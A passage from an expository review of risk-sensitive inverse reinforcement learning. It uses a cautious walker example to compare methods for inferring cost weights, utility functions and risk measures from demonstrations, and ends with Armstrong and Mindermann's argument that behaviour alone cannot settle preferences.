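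That check cannot separate the first two rows, since both are genuine products, but their other check can, by comparing the cost weights that the corners imply. If those weights differ widely, as they do in these two rows, the data don't determine how much of the behavior is caution. More demonstrations with the same gusts won't help, but a choice between certain effort and certain damage would, because only the risk-neutral walker would accept ten times as much effort to avoid the damage. In a simulation with three cost features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights were close to each other and to the true weights.

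For drivers who look several moves ahead, Singh and colleagues replaced the linear program with a maximum-likelihood fit. They fixed the direction each side of the envelope faces, then adjusted the sides' positions and the cost weights together to make the observed driving as probable as possible under the noisily rational model. This method tolerates slips, but the fitted envelope no longer has to contain the true one. It also needs enough data to estimate the extra parameters. Singh and colleagues attribute some of their wrong predictions about the most cautious driver to slight overfitting of the envelope.

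With less data, a model with fewer parameters may do better. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) describe the expert's attitude to risk by how strongly the expert reacts at each step to outcomes that are better or worse than expected. In the simplest version, good surprises are multiplied by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, and an action's value is the expectation at which these weighted surprises balance on average. The 2% ledge then has a cost of 4 at κ = 0, 7.8 at κ = 0.5 and 17.5 at κ = 0.8. The walker switches to the detour at about κ = 0.62.

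In this model, κ represents the caution, so the cost of a fall can stay at 100. Ratliff and Mazumdar also use a version based on prospect theory, with separate parameters for gains and losses. They fit the model by gradually reducing its mismatch with observed behavior. The engineer must choose the form of the reaction in advance, and if that form is wrong, a learner with adjustable costs will compensate by changing them. Singh and colleagues add that each adjustment requires solving the expert's whole planning problem again, which is slow in large environments.

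### Learning a utility function from several environments

Unlike these models, Lazzati and Metelli's allows for an expert whose choices depend on past winnings. It gives the expert a known reward for the task and an unknown utility function of the total reward. The learner infers only the utility function, so it cannot change the reward.

The entropic walker shows why a learner needs more than one environment to estimate a utility curve. Suppose the disutility of a safe crossing is 0 and that of a crossing with a fall is 1. The disutility of the detour is then the chance of a fall at which the walker is indifferent between the two paths, about 0.33% for θ = 0.05. A learner that observes the walker avoid the 2% ledge can infer only that this disutility is at most 0.02. If it also observes the walker cross at 0.3% and take the detour at 0.4%, it can narrow the range to between 0.003 and 0.004.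 These comparisons locate only one point on the utility curve, and a detour with a cost of 40 would need its own comparisons.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that observing behavior in a single environment can be insufficient for every use they consider. Two utility functions that explain the same behavior can share no optimal policy after either the rewards or the transitions change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is nearly optimal under one can lose at least 1 under the other, and the values they assign to a policy can differ by 1. These errors are large for a short task on the scale the paper uses.

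But they also prove that the learner can identify the utility function exactly if it sees all the deterministic optimal policies for every possible set of transitions and rewards. Nobody can collect that much data. The result shows that enough variety in environments would remove the ambiguity, but not how many environments an engineer needs.

Their two algorithms do different jobs. CATY-UL tests a proposed utility function by calculating how far the expert's behavior falls short of the best possible under it, and adding up the shortfalls across environments. TRACTOR-UL searches for a function that passes such a test:

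1. Start with any increasing utility function and compute the best plan in each environment.
2. Compare the totals this plan produces with the totals the expert produced.
3. Raise the utility of totals that the expert reached more often than the plan did, lower it for totals that the expert reached less often, and repeat.

Both algorithms include the reward so far in the state, rounded to keep the number of states manageable.

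When Lazzati and Metelli ran the search on answers from members of their lab, it converged much faster with very large adjustments. They explain that the search doesn't need to be precise because many utility functions fit one person's answers in one environment. The function it found may therefore be quite different from the person's own. In simulations with several environments, fewer functions fit, so smaller adjustments could work better.

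The method depends on starting with the correct reward. If the engineer supplies one that a risk-neutral learner inferred from the same demonstrations, that reward may already explain the behavior, and the algorithm can return a nearly straight utility function and leave the surcharge in place. It is safer to infer the reward first, where outcomes are certain, and then learn the utility function where they are uncertain. Rawat and Rust cite a result that, for a risk-neutral expert, enough variety in the transitions makes a learned reward transfer. Learning a cautious expert's utility function requires varied gambles as well. Lazzati and Metelli leave to future work the problem of learning both the reward and the utility function from the same data.

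### Rewards that vary by chance

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses a related problem, in which the same action in the same state can bring different rewards. Wu and colleagues infer a probability distribution for each reward instead of a single number. They use first-order stochastic dominance to compare the expert's total rewards with the learner's. One distribution dominates another if its chance of exceeding any given threshold is at least as high. The learner adjusts the reward distributions to make the expert's totals come as close as possible to dominating its own. At the same time, it trains a policy to do well by a chosen risk measure.

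Because the policy already includes caution, the rewards don't have to. But the engineer chooses the risk measure in advance, and in the main experiments it was CVaR at level 0.05. A wrong level brings the original problem back in a milder form. A learner that assumes CVaR at level α and sees the walker value the 2% ledge at 22 has to solve

2 + (0.02/α)F = 22,

so, provided that α is at least 0.02, it infers a fall cost of 1,000α. For this walker, a level of 0.1 gives the correct cost of 100. A level of 0.05 gives 50, and a level of 0.2 gives 200. Risk neutrality corresponds to α = 1 and gives 1,000. Even a rough guess at the expert's caution is therefore much better than assuming none.

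Wu and colleagues similarly report that, in simulations, their method wasn't sensitive to the choice of risk measure as long as it was reasonably close to the expert's. In one task, a running robot had a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 whenever it went too fast. An expert trained to be cautious scored 3,540, and their learner scored 3,469. Copying the expert's actions scored 2,828, and a method that assumes risk neutrality scored 1,259. The comparison favors their method, because the experts and the learner both used CVaR. The learner was also tested on the task it had trained on, so the scores are little evidence of how well it transfers to other tasks. They leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

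Random rewards create a further ambiguity. In a small grid experiment, a cautious agent went to the more reliable of two goals in nine out of ten runs, and the method correctly inferred that the reward at the other goal varied. But an agent that valued the other goal less might have behaved the same way. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recover a unique true reward and that its result depends partly on their starting assumptions.

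### Choosing what the expert faces

Many demonstrations add nothing to what the learner knows about the expert's caution. In the gust example, once the learner has seen the walker keep 2 meters from the edge, a hundred more such walks leave the envelope unchanged. Chen and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the next disturbance. For each candidate, their algorithm predicts the direction in which the expert's response would cut into the envelope, and favors candidates whose cuts differ most from earlier ones.

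Chen and colleagues tested this on six randomly generated system-expert pairs, with 30 runs each. The fitted envelope predicted the expert's actions accurately after fewer demonstrations than with random disturbances, and its progress varied less between runs. Their test with people was weaker because the lead car's moves were still random, and they checked afterwards whether their method would have favored the moves that proved informative.

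The approach requires the robot to control the hazard, as it does when the person must prepare for the robot's own movements. It also assumes that the person's attitude to risk stays fixed, but the questioning can undermine this. If a lead car brakes more often to learn about the driver, the driver learns to expect frequent braking. Chen and colleagues accept that people adapt to what they see. Telling drivers the odds on each trial would reduce the problem, since they would have less to learn from the car's behavior.

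Lazzati and Metelli describe a related method by Cheng and colleagues, which models the expert with CVaR and designs new environments to narrow down the remaining explanations. Neither method corrects wrong costs. Chen and colleagues used their first 40 rounds for ordinary sampling, partly to estimate the costs before choosing any disturbances.

### What behavior alone cannot settle

All of these methods limit in advance how the expert might turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner can infer without such limits. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from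 that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behavior.

On the hill, all of these descriptions predict that the walker takes the detour:

- The walker gives a fall a cost of 100 and minimizes CVaR.
- The walker gives a fall a cost of 1,000 and minimizes average cost.
- The walker enjoys falling and always does the opposite of what CVaR would recommend.
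- The walker has no preferences and takes detours by rote.

Observing more hills can rule out the second description, as it did when the chance of a fall rose to 30%, but not the third, because changing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior the same in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the learner's most favorable case, where it knows exactly what the person would do in every state. Even then, if the learner assumes nothing about the planner, for any policy it adopts there is a reward function that fits the behavior and makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

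Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any reward and planner that fit the behavior can be run to generate it, so their program can't be much shorter than one for the behavior alone. The description of a walker who acts by rote is hardly longer than that minimum. The reversed description, in which the walker secretly enjoys falling, sounds contrived but needs only a few extra instructions to change the signs. A realistic account of human preferences and biases is likely to be longer than the rote description and about as long as the reversed one, so choosing the shortest would either favor the wrong answer or fail to decide between them. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language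 and a contrived language could make any description short.

The learner therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which it can't deduce from behavior. The methods for fitting caution already rely on several. An expert with a coherent risk measure never prefers a plan that costs more in every outcome, which rules out the walker who enjoys falling. A coherent measure also assigns a cost that is certain a risk equal to the cost itself, so an engineer can infer costs from moments without uncertainty. Comparing environments also requires assuming that the expert's costs and attitude to risk stay the same. A price from outside the demonstrations, such as a repair bill, can replace some of these assumptions, but only if the expert cares about the bill as much as the engineer supposes.

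These assumptions are plausible for a walker or a driver and are enough to separate the cost of a fall from the caution about it, but they don't show whether the caution is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often judge each other irrational and often agree on those judgments, which suggests that people share assumptions a learner could use. The engineer could tell the walker the odds and the average cost of each path, then ask whether the detour still seems right. If the walker says yes, there is a good case for the robot to copy the caution when it acts on the walker's behalf. Giving that answer more weight than the walker's past crossings is itself a normative assumption, which the engineer has to make openly.
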